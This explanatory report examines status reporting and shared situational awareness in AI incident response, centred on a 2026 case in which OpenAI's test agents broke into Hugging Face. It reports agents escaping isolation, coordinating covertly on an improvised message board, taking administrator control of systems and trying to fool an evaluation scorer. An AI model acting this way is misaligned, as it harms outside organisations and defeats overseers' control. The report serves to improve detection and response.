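# Status reports and shared situational awareness in AI incident response

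## What status reports are for and who needs them in an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or is attacked. The people who first see the evidence are seldom the ones who can stop a training run, warn a victim or tell the public. An engineer reading logs may notice that an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks mostly on its own) has contacted a computer outside its test. An executive may have to decide whether to halt the run. The company that owns the computer could disconnect it, but its staff may not know that anything has happened. A government agency could warn other companies if someone has told it about the incident.

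Status reports carry information across these gaps. A status report, or situation report, is a dated account that responders write during an incident, stating what they know, what has changed, what they are doing and what they need. They usually work in a reporting cycle in which they collect information, check it, send it, act on it and start again. They may also keep a common operating picture, a single display or document that shows the state of the incident and is shared by all the responding organisations.

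Crisis response teams need information that people can absorb quickly, with clear cues for action. Van de Walle (2016) describes team members as usually collecting information within their own speciality and handing it over raw. A log extract sent to a chief executive, however accurate, is hard to absorb quickly and gives no clear cues for action.

### Three levels of awareness

The standard account of what a reader should take from a report comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided situational awareness into three levels. These are perception (noticing the relevant facts), comprehension (understanding what they mean), and projection (anticipating what will happen next).

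Suppose a developer is testing forty copies of an agent overnight. At 02:10 a security analyst sees in the logs that one copy has sent requests to a server belonging to a small software company. At this point she has only perceived an event. She then checks the test instructions and finds that the server was not part of the test and that nobody told the agent to contact it. She now comprehends that the requests were not a planned exercise and may have harmed an outside company. The last step is projection. The other thirty-nine copies run with the same settings and a new batch starts at 04:00, so more copies will probably do the same unless someone pauses them.

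A report is more useful the further up these levels it goes. An executive who wakes at 02:30 to the message "unexpected traffic from one agent, investigating" has no reason to act. If the analyst adds that other copies may follow and that the next batch starts at 04:00, the executive has a decision to make before then. But the higher levels are less certain. Anyone with access can check a log entry, whereas the forecast about the other copies rests on the analyst's judgement, so she should mark it as a forecast.

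Several people can each understand a situation well without understanding it in the same way. Gonzalez, Saner, Endsley and colleagues therefore distinguish between an individual's awareness, the awareness two team members share, and the awareness of a team or organisation. Shared situational awareness means that several people have the same accurate understanding of the matters on which their decisions depend on each other. Agreement alone is not enough, since two people can agree and both be wrong.

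A team can have shared awareness without everyone knowing everything. Saner (2009) points out that team members often hold specialised knowledge and rely on one another to do their jobs, so the overlap in what two people know matters only where their tasks make the same demands. CNA's *Defining and measuring shared situational awareness* likewise describes a group picture that people build from whatever overlap between their individual pictures the mission requires. In the example, the company's lawyer doesn't need to read the logs, but the lawyer and the analyst must agree on whether anyone has telephoned the software company, because if each believes the other has called, nobody will.

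A common operating picture helps people reach shared situation awareness but doesn't guarantee it. *Cognition in crisis management teams* (2020), a review of how researchers define such terms, lists the two separately. The distinction matters in practice because two people can read "agent stopped" on the same screen, and one can believe that a single copy has stopped while the other believes that all forty have.

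### Who has to decide what

The parties to an AI incident control different things, so they face different decisions. The table lists one decision for each party and the facts needed to make it. Evaluators here are the people, often from outside the developer, who test a model's abilities and safety. Infrastructure providers are the companies that rent out the computers the agents run on.

| Party | A decision it must make | Facts the decision needs |
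|---|---|---|
| Developer's researchers | Whether to pause other runs | What the agent's task was, what it did, which runs share its model and settings |
| Developer's security staff | Which access to revoke first | Which systems the agent reached, which credentials it holds, whether it is still active |
| Developer's executives | Whether to halt a whole programme and tell outsiders | The extent of the harm, the cost of stopping, the time by which waiting makes matters worse |
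| Evaluators | Whether to stop similar tests for other clients | What the test permitted, whether the cause lay in the model or in the test's set-up |
| Infrastructure providers | Whether to suspend an account or a machine | Which accounts and machines, during which hours, what evidence a suspension would destroy |
| Affected organisations | Whether to take a system offline | Which of their systems, when, what the agent read or changed, whether it can return |
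| Governments | Whether to warn others or offer help | Who else is exposed, whether the developer has contained the agent, what remains unknown |

The right-hand column shows that almost every party needs to know whether the agent is still active, which systems it reached and when. These facts belong at the core of any status report, while much of the rest can be limited to the parties that will use it.

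The decisions also interfere with one another. An infrastructure provider that wipes a machine to stop an agent may destroy logs that an affected company could have used to find out what it lost. If that company blocks the agent's traffic without telling the developer, the developer may see the traffic stop and conclude that its own fix worked. Each party acted sensibly on what it knew, but the result is worse than if they had talked first.

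Authority is also spread out within a single company. In SC Media's *Preparing for AI-enabled incidents*, security staff work out what happened, legal staff judge whether the company must notify anyone, finance deals with fraudulent payments, communications deals with customers, and business leaders may have to decide whether an important system keeps running. By its account, executives need to know which decisions are coming and who has the authority to make them, but can do without a technical explanation of the attack.

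Affected organisations are in the weakest position, because they depend on a developer that may not yet know it has harmed them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, lists some long delays from 2026. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Mitiga sells security services and its executive chose these cases to make a point, so they do not establish how long a typical victim waits. The delays also differ in kind, and better status reports could not have shortened the one in Philadelphia, because nobody had noticed anything to report.

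### Where status reporting fits

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title. People often blur them by using "incident reporting" for any message about an incident. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

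Information sharing, as the Forum uses the term, is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions, usually before any specific incident, and is meant to support learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. It generally runs one way, from company to authority, within a set period and often under a legal duty, and it gives the authority oversight. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering, in real time and under uncertainty. The affected developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead it, with help from outside lawyers, forensic specialists and, in serious cases, government agencies.

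Status reports are part of incident response. In the overnight example, the analyst's message at 02:30 is a status report. The form the developer later files with a regulator is a notification, and a talk to other developers about the lessons, perhaps a month later, is information sharing. All three may contain the same facts, but readers can use them for different purposes, so they go out of date at different rates. A notification can be complete and correct on the day the lawyers approve it and still be useless to someone deciding that evening whether to reconnect a server.

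The boundary is not strict, because an agency that receives a notification may later join the response. But the notification does not equip it to help. As the Frontier Model Forum says, requiring organisations to report does not create the capacity to respond. The Forum also argues for narrow definitions of a reportable incident and for timelines that leave room for analysis. Its members would have to meet the reporting requirements and have an interest in keeping them light. That is a reason to examine these recommendations with some care, but the distinction between the three activities does not depend on them.

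### Why AI incidents are hard to report on

Organisations have been writing status reports on computer break-ins for decades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used guidance on incident response, held a workshop on 14 May 2026 on what AI changes about this work. More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and civil society took part. NIST published the findings in November 2026 as Internal Report 8621, which records practitioners' experiences and expectations but does not measure how responses went.

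One difficulty is that the AI system can be the source of the harm as well as its target. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the opening slides for the workshop, proposed two categories of incident. In the first, someone compromises the security of an AI system, for example by stealing a model or corrupting its training data. The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction, which can happen without a security breach.

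In October 2026, three US agencies narrowed the second category in voluntary key practices for companies that train and evaluate agents. They defined a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. (The agencies write "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, a term that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces to an executive order on what to call AI.) According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a document, the result is not a control incident. A near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

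This definition depends on the cause of the event, which nobody knows at 02:10. The analyst can see that the agent contacted the server, but it may take weeks to establish whether it did so because of something an outsider planted. A team that waits to report the event until it has classified it will therefore report late. It can instead describe the observed action and leave the category open.

When one company's AI agent enters another company's systems, each company holds only part of the evidence. The affected company sees an intrusion by an unknown party. The developer may have a full record of the agent's actions without realising that any of them touched a real company. The developer has the more informative evidence, but also more to lose by sharing it.

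Engineers investigating a software fault usually try to reproduce it. ExecutiveGov's account of the NIST report explains that this may be difficult after an AI incident, because AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions. A failed attempt to reproduce the incident is therefore weak evidence that the danger has passed, and a status report that offers it as reassurance could mislead readers. The original logs matter more, but responders may not hold them. Workshop participants noted that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the technical records, and they asked for contracts that settle in advance who must notify whom and who must hand over evidence. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, also describes a tension at the workshop between keeping prompts, outputs and tool-use records for investigators and protecting the private information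 in them.

Even good logs may not show why an agent made a choice. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that existing response frameworks do not adequately cover decisions whose grounds nobody can observe. Responders may then not know how far an incident extends, and may shut down far more than they need to. In the example, an executive who cannot learn whether one copy or all forty have the fault may suspend every agent the company runs. That could well be the right choice for an hour, but it becomes expensive if no later report allows the executive to narrow the suspension.

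Speed is the remaining difficulty. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 360 in an hour, and forty such agents take 14,400. A report that was accurate when the analyst wrote it may be out of date when the executive reads it. Cutting off one machine may not stop the activity, because an agent can act through several connected services. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may outrun human responders, and the workshop report, as quoted by MeriTalk, concludes that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete". SC Media observes that many company plans assume there will be time to investigate and consult.

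Some actions, such as pausing other copies of the AI system, can't wait for even a quickly written status report, so they have to happen automatically or on authority given in advance. The report then informs slower decisions about whom to warn, what to restart and when. NIST plans to revise its main incident response guide, with one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, but it has set no deadlines. For now, organisations must work out for themselves how to share these reports.

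### Three views of how they should travel

One view is that a single incident commander should direct the response and receive reports on a fixed cycle, so that everyone plans from the same information at the same time. Another is that responders should keep a live record and speak directly to whoever needs an answer. This view draws support from distributed situation awareness, the theory that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and tools, whose pictures of the situation must be compatible but need not be identical. A third view is that the most important gaps are between organisations, so the law should set who must notify governments and by when, while organisations voluntarily share what responders need in the meantime.

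## What each organisation knew during the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in May and June. Hugging Face spent a week investigating without knowing whose agents had attacked it. For three days of that week, the two companies were in touch without realising they were dealing with the same event.

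Few AI incidents have left so much published evidence about who knew what. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, while it was still working on the incident. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. An outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. Two of its investigators were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI reviewing what the agents had done. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response from the investigation, so most of what is known about OpenAI's staff comes from OpenAI.

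The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each worked in its own sealed-off environment, and OpenAI intended them to have no contact with one another. But they shared Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI used internally to store software packages, and they began leaving notes for each other there, on what OpenAI calls the message board. The table tracks what each company knew about the message board and the attack.

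| Date (2026) | Who knew | What they knew | Who did not know | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet against the rules | OpenAI's incident-response leaders | OpenAI records no decision |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were scanning the internal network and using Artifactory as a message board | OpenAI's incident-response leaders | To let the run continue |
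| 5–6 July | OpenAI's responders and their leaders | An intruder had administrator control of Artifactory | The leaders did not know about the message board or what it meant | To rebuild Artifactory, block the weakness and tell JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI staff who approved the restart | The rebuilt Artifactory was running | Probably still the leaders, about the message board | To restart cyber evaluations |
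| 13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder was inside its production systems | OpenAI | To lock the intruder out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, then the public | An autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion | Neither company knew whose system it was | To publish a disclosure and inform law enforcement |
| 17 July | Both companies | Hugging Face had suffered a breach | Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI asked, as a customer, about its own data |
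| 19 July | OpenAI's responders | ExploitGym agents were active in OpenAI's own systems | Neither company had seen the connection | To start stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | Both companies | Their evidence matched | The public | To block ExploitGym entirely and contain the agents |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were behind the breach | The public had not heard that OpenAI staff saw warnings in May and June | OpenAI published an account |

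### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI describes the May observation in one sentence, saying that an internal team saw an agent engage in message board activity and saw "instances of disallowed internet access". OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom the team told. In the summer, after the attack, several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Because the researchers said this after the attack, it doesn't show how many people knew in May.

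On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a scan that checks which services other computers on a network offer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June, but OpenAI dates that discovery to 5 July.

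The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July, and while restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover. They took the system offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a clean replacement. By then OpenAI staff had noticed the message board at least twice, but OpenAI said the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

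OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the clean replacement also erased the messages from the running system. The old storage still held evidence, but anyone who looked at the new Artifactory on 6 July would have found no message board. The leaders had found a security weakness, blocked it and reported it to the software's maker, and OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it first detected any of this activity on 19 July.

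### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a pattern across several alerts revealed the intrusion. Working out what had happened was harder because the log of the attacker's actions held more than 17,000 entries. Most of those actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports from Hugging Face's later account, but defenders still had to separate the failures from the successes.

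Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of the usual days. An organisation without such a model ready may lose that time.

The disclosure of 16 July is a good example of a public status report. Hugging Face listed what the intruder had reached and what staff had fixed, and asked users to replace their access tokens. It also said it did not know whether the breach had affected partner or customer data, or which model had powered the attack. It considered a hosted model with its safeguards defeated and an open-weight model without any, but did not list a developer's own test as a possibility.

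OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in early August, dates this contact to 16 July, while OpenAI's later report gives the 17th. The question was sensible for a customer, but OpenAI's own servers held the agents' messages, including credentials taken from Hugging Face, and nobody had a reason to look there. Hugging Face's investigation found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory. OpenAI mentions this only in its account of 20 July and does not say when Hugging Face found it. If Hugging Face already had the name on the 17th, a broader question, such as whether OpenAI recognised any of the addresses involved, could have connected the two investigations three days sooner.

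On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. At first they saw no sign that Hugging Face was involved. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials.

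Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them, and that OpenAI's Artifactory and the same Organization 1 account had appeared in its own investigation. Within one exchange, the companies had good reason to think they were investigating the same incident. That day the news site Axios still attributed the attack to an unnamed "AI agent framework" in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). OpenAI identified its models publicly on 21 July.

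In the first conversation, on 17 July, OpenAI raised a concern about its data. In the second, on 20 July, it brought specific credentials, which Hugging Face could check against its own list. Two organisations can compare credentials, addresses and account names before either has a theory of the incident. Here they arrived at one by making the comparison, almost by accident, since OpenAI was asking for a clean-up and was not trying to identify the attacker.

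The organisations agreed that it was one incident but understood it differently. In a summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face described a single agent trying to cheat the evaluation. It inferred that the agent had targeted it because it might host models, datasets and reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' records, found hundreds of agents cooperating. The agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and stealing answers came second. OpenAI needed this information to decide which other tests might end the same way, though Hugging Face could lock out its intruder without it.

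### A shutdown that was not complete

After OpenAI understood the scale of the problem, teams from across the company reported regularly to its executives. At least one status claim from this period needed correcting. According to OpenAI, all workloads involving the family of internal research models "were reported shut down" by 23 July, and staff had locked away the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But on 29 July staff shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. This checkpoint had been receiving little traffic. A company may have many versions of one model in different places.

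OpenAI also says, in a statement that falls between these two, that on 25 July it stopped all training and inference (the running of a trained model) related to the research model at issue and models derived from it. If all workloads had ended by the 23rd, it isn't obvious what remained to stop on the 25th, and OpenAI does not reconcile the statements. They may cover different things, for instance if derivative models did not count as part of the family, or the claim of the 23rd may have been wrong in more than one way.

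An executive who read "all workloads shut down" on 24 July would reasonably have stopped worrying about this family of models. Like "agent stopped" in the earlier example, the phrase left its scope unclear. It may have been true of every workload on the list staff were using, while the list was incomplete. A more careful report would have dated the list, named who had checked each entry, and said that the search for unlisted checkpoints was continuing. That report would have been less comforting on 23 July but still true on the 29th. OpenAI reports no harm from the leftover checkpoint.

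### Which chances people missed, and how

Endsley's three levels suggest that people can fail to notice something, fail to understand it, or fail to anticipate what follows. In an organisation, they can also fail to pass on what they have noticed. The missed chances in this incident include all four kinds of failure.

The late May observation looks like a failure to pass on information. The team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access, and could have reported both without further analysis. On 27 June responders noticed the same kind of behaviour and linked it to the right evaluation, but they seem not to have understood how serious it was, and the leaders did not learn of their finding. The leaders therefore misunderstood the compromise of 5 July because they lacked information that colleagues already had. They saw a damaged system with a security hole. If they had known about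 the June finding, they might have seen a group of agents that shared what they learned and would probably go on doing so.

The restart of 7 July was a failure to anticipate. OpenAI had blocked one route, but it was about to run the same kind of agents on the same kind of tasks, with a new Artifactory within reach. WIRED quotes Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy, who asks why OpenAI wasn't monitoring the tests by then if it had signals that agents were attacking Artifactory. His question is fair even if nobody foresaw an attack on Hugging Face, because close monitoring would have been a reasonable precaution against a repeat, however unlikely the leaders thought it was.

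From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI failed to notice what was happening. This is the longest gap and the one that better detection would most directly close. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Even if the estimate is right, there is reason for caution, because a tool raised an alert on 27 June and people looked into it, but the evaluation continued.

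The 17 July contact is harder to classify. It could be called a failure to understand, because Hugging Face had described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and what looked like security research software, which fits what OpenAI had been running that week. But the description might also have fitted other developers' tests, and the people at OpenAI who knew about ExploitGym may not have been involved in a customer's enquiry about its data.

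Wijk and colleagues searched all the agent records they had for signs that an agent had tried to alert a human. They found three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so, but none in which it did. Agents also rarely reasoned about hiding from people, as opposed to fooling the automatic scorer or getting past automatic security checks. Much of the evidence was therefore not hidden, but few people could have read it. The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that made mistakes.

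### What the June responders could have concluded

The decision of 27 June should be judged on the information the on-call staff had at the time, because early warnings seem obvious to anyone who knows the outcome.

The on-call staff could easily have mistaken an alert about scanning for a noisy test that had gone beyond its limits, because ExploitGym tests hacking and an agent that scans a network is doing something close to what the test asks for. They also had no precedent to learn from, since OpenAI describes the attack that followed as the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in August that the working theory in early July was "wildly different from what we know now". Even people who knew the outcome and had the agents' records misread them. Wijk and colleagues thought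 the word "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts the on-call staff handled that month or how many were false alarms, which would help in judging their response.

However, the responders had evidence beyond a scan. They had found agents exchanging messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and using a package store to move through the network. The test required neither. From this, the responders could reasonably have concluded that the isolation had failed in at least two ways and that they did not know how far the failure went, but they could not have concluded that the agents would attack another company two weeks later.

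Letting the run continue in June was a defensible judgement about risk if the staff thought they were looking at test noise. Not reporting the finding above the on-call level is much harder to defend. A message telling the response leaders that isolated agents were communicating, and that nobody knew when this had started, would have taken a few minutes to write. It would have been worth sending whether or not the agents turned out to be dangerous. If someone had connected it with the May observation of forbidden internet access, the leaders would have begun responding to the 5 July compromise with a very different idea of its cause. OpenAI doesn't say whether the June responders knew about the May observation.

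This assumes that nobody sent such a message. OpenAI's phrase "not apparent" could also mean that the leaders received a report but didn't take it in. That would call for a different remedy, because requiring staff to report does little good if leaders don't absorb the reports.

### Why the message board did not reach security leaders

In August, OpenAI told the public in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been exchanging messages since May. Willison's timeline of the talk covers what the agents did in those weeks but doesn't mention any staff seeing it. The report of 26 August added that staff had seen it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* led with this.

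WIRED concluded that some employees had clearly known about the message board, but that it was unclear why they seemingly had not raised it with Stuckey and the other executives responsible for security. Stuckey had already written on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". An OpenAI spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier, and said that its continuing work would improve coordination and response. The spokesperson did not explain why the information had not reached the executives.

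OpenAI's report offers a partial explanation. It says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It also describes agents finding unintended shortcuts as a long-standing and common problem in training. A research team that sees such shortcuts every week may treat a message board as another one, and security staff may treat it as a by-product of a hacking test. Both groups would then have classified it as something that did not need reporting to the security leadership. This is an inference from OpenAI's description of its work, and no one at the company has confirmed it in these accounts.

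Inquiries by US states may produce better evidence. Attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the incident, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena. Internal messages from May and June could show who told whom.

### OpenAI's four planned changes

OpenAI says it is expanding its plan for AI safety incidents to include a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Each of the protocol's four parts corresponds to something that went wrong.

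- **Escalation triggers.** OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. Its examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The internal team saw both in late May.
- **An escalation protocol.** Staff will sort and pass on concerns whether they come from an automatic monitor or from an employee. The May team would have had somewhere to send its observation.
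- **Response ownership.** OpenAI will specify which teams must take part in a response to misaligned behaviour. Safety researchers might then have looked at the June finding alongside the on-call staff.
- **Decision rights.** OpenAI will settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. This covers the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

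The list of triggers can contain only behaviours that somebody has thought of, and OpenAI itself says that agents behave in novel ways. A separate rule for its monitoring system may do more. When that system pages the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would have needed proof that nothing was wrong. But the rule as OpenAI describes it applies to pages, so an employee who notices something odd, as the May team did, still depends on the escalation protocol.

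The four changes also deal mainly with information inside OpenAI. Clearer decision rights could help OpenAI notify an affected company sooner once it knows that its agents are involved, but they would not have helped on 17 July, when it didn't know. OpenAI also announced no routine for comparing evidence with other companies that report an attack.

OpenAI lists the protocol under the heading "Changes made", but most of the text below it describes work still to be done. The protocol "will" establish triggers, and the company "is developing" the framework for them. Wijk and colleagues could not say how much of this work was complete, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its planned remedies. The most useful evidence would be a dated record of a real alert under the new protocol, showing when it reached someone with the authority to stop a run and what that person did.

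## The case for fixed reporting cycles under one command

People who respond to a large emergency have often never worked together. A fire captain arriving from another county needs to know whom to report to, what the local crews' terms mean, and when the next plan will be decided. Emergency managers settle these matters in advance. One person directs the response, everyone plans at the same set times, and people share information on standard forms that a stranger can read and act on.

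In this view, the reporting schedule matters as much as the commander. When people know when their information is due, the commander doesn't have to chase it and they don't have to answer the same question repeatedly. The commander also notices when a team's report is missing. Crews get one set of orders for each operational period, the fixed span for which the command sets objectives, instead of a new instruction each time somebody learns something. The best-known version of this approach is the Incident Command System, which fire agencies in California developed in the 1970s.

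### The fires of 1970

Between 22 September and 4 October 1970, 17 major wildfires burned half a million acres of southern California, killed 16 people and destroyed nearly 700 buildings. *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980), an account of the research programme that followed, says the fire services cooperated well but had no central source of accurate, current information about the fires across the region. Each agency had to find out for itself, and nobody could easily decide which fire most needed the few crews and engines available. Agencies also used different radio frequencies and different words for the same things. The U.S. Forest Service adds that too many people reported to one supervisor, and it thinks the worst problem was probably unclear or unstated objectives.

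Congress first saw this as an equipment problem. A House subcommittee wanted researchers at Riverside, California, to concentrate on mapping fires from aircraft and sending the results to command centres in real time. The researchers and the fire agencies soon concluded that the agencies also needed a way to plan together using the information.

The programme, called FIRESCOPE, produced two systems. The Incident Command System organises the response to a single incident. The Multiagency Coordination System works above it, collecting information from across the region and helping agencies decide how to divide resources among incidents, but it has no authority of its own over operations.

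FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* records that the partner agencies did not formally agree on common terms and procedures until 1976, six years after the fires. The Los Angeles Fire Department adopted the system in 1978, and the state's forestry and emergency agencies followed in 1980. By 1981 its use outside firefighting was growing. A 2003 presidential directive made it central to the National Incident Management System, which federal agencies must use. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) restates that requirement and sets minimum training for staff who may have to respond.

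### One cycle, step by step

The incident commander has a small staff for safety, public information and liaison with other organisations. Four section chiefs run operations, planning, logistics and finance. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *ICS Forms Booklet* (2010) contains the forms they use, including those most important for following a reporting cycle.

| Form | What it contains | Who prepares it | Who acts on it |
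|---|---|---|---|
| ICS 201, incident briefing | A map or sketch, the situation and its dangers, objectives, actions with times, who holds which post, resources ordered and arrived | The first incident commander | The incoming commander and section chiefs |
| ICS 215, operational planning worksheet | The work proposed for the next period and the resources it needs | The operations chief | The staff at the planning meeting |
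| ICS 202, incident objectives | Objectives for the next period and where to place emphasis | The planning section, with the commander's approval | Every supervisor |
| ICS 203 and 204, assignment lists | Who fills each post and what each team must do | The resources unit, with the operations chief for ICS 204 | Supervisors and their teams |
| ICS 209, incident status summary | Events since the last summary, harm done, forecasts, resources needed | The situation unit leader or planning chief | Officials above the incident who can send help |

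The overnight example of the forty agents shows how the forms fit together. The analyst who sees the stray requests at 02:10 is the incident commander, because under this system the first responder holds command until somebody takes over. She does not have to wait for a plan. If she has authority to pause the other copies, she pauses them.

At 03:00 a more senior colleague arrives to take command. The analyst hands him an incident briefing and talks him through it. The first page of a wildfire briefing is a map of the fire and the areas it threatens. Here, a diagram of the machines and accounts involved would serve the same purpose. The analyst also lists what she has done and when, what she plans next, who is working on the problem, and whom she has called but not yet reached. Under FEMA's procedure, the pages on the situation then go to the people who track events, and the pages on staff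 and equipment go to those who track resources.

The new commander now sets objectives for the first operational period, say from 03:30 to 07:30. FEMA recommends objectives that begin with an action and are specific, measurable, realistic and tied to a time. Unlike "Contain the agents", the objective "Confirm by 03:45 that all forty copies have stopped, and cancel the 04:00 batch" meets that standard. It also removes the ambiguity in a message such as "agent stopped".

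The objectives are developed into a plan over two meetings. At the tactics meeting, the operations chief proposes how to achieve them and uses the planning worksheet to list the people and equipment required, while the safety officer checks the proposal for dangers. At the planning meeting, the other chiefs say whether they can support it. The logistics chief might point out that the only engineer who can search for unlisted copies of the model has been awake for twenty hours. The planning section then assembles the incident action plan. The objectives form is usually its cover, followed by the assignment lists and a communications plan. The commander approves the plan, supervisors hear it at a briefing, and the teams carry it out. Before the period ends, the planning section gathers the results and the next cycle begins.

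Responders get their instructions from the action plan. Most of what this report calls status reporting is done on a separate form, the incident status summary, which goes to people outside the immediate response. FEMA does not intend it for every incident, since most are short and need no outside help. Agencies set a threshold, such as a threat to life or a certain number of crews committed, and once an incident crosses it, the planning staff typically send a summary once a day or once per operational period.

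Much of the summary is about the future, with separate spaces for how the incident may develop, what it may threaten and which resources responders will need after 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours. This requires the writer to reach what Endsley calls projection, the level that hurried reports most often leave out. The summary also has a named author, an approver and a stated period that begins where the last summary ended. FEMA asks for the best information that is available and verifiable at the time, and asks the writer to say whether certain counts, such as the number of missing people, are estimates.

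FEMA describes the summary as a "snapshot in time" and warns that readers may have newer information on some points, so it advises agencies to agree on which sources to trust once a summary goes out of date. The summary also influences an incident's priority and its share of scarce resources, which gives people a reason to fill it in promptly. But this influence may also tempt a commander who is short of resources to make the next 24 hours look worse than he expects.

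### When several organisations share command

When a fire crosses a county line, two chiefs are in charge of it, and neither has legal power over the other's land. Chase explains that under FIRESCOPE, each agency keeps full command within its own jurisdiction unless it agrees otherwise. The agencies' commanders coordinate their planning and supplies from one command post.

Emergency managers now call this arrangement unified command. The commanders agree on one set of objectives and one action plan, then each directs their own organisation's part of it. In FEMA's example, six people share the commander's box on the status summary. They come from the police and fire departments of Minneapolis and St. Paul, the US Army Corps of Engineers and the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Unified command preserves the single plan, which matters more to strangers arriving at the scene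 than the number of commanders. But it depends on the commanders agreeing, and Chase admits that consensus among the fire agencies "remained an elusive goal" while they designed the system.

The closest US counterpart for computer attacks is the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which a presidential directive created in 2016. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers it in the chapter on significant incidents. The government forms such a group when an attack is likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety. It did so in December 2020, after Russian hackers broke into agencies through software made by SolarWinds.

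The plan divides the work into four lines of effort. The Department of Justice, acting through the FBI, leads threat response, which means investigating and pursuing the attacker. CISA leads asset response, which means helping victims protect and repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. The affected organisation handles the effects on its own operations, customers and staff.

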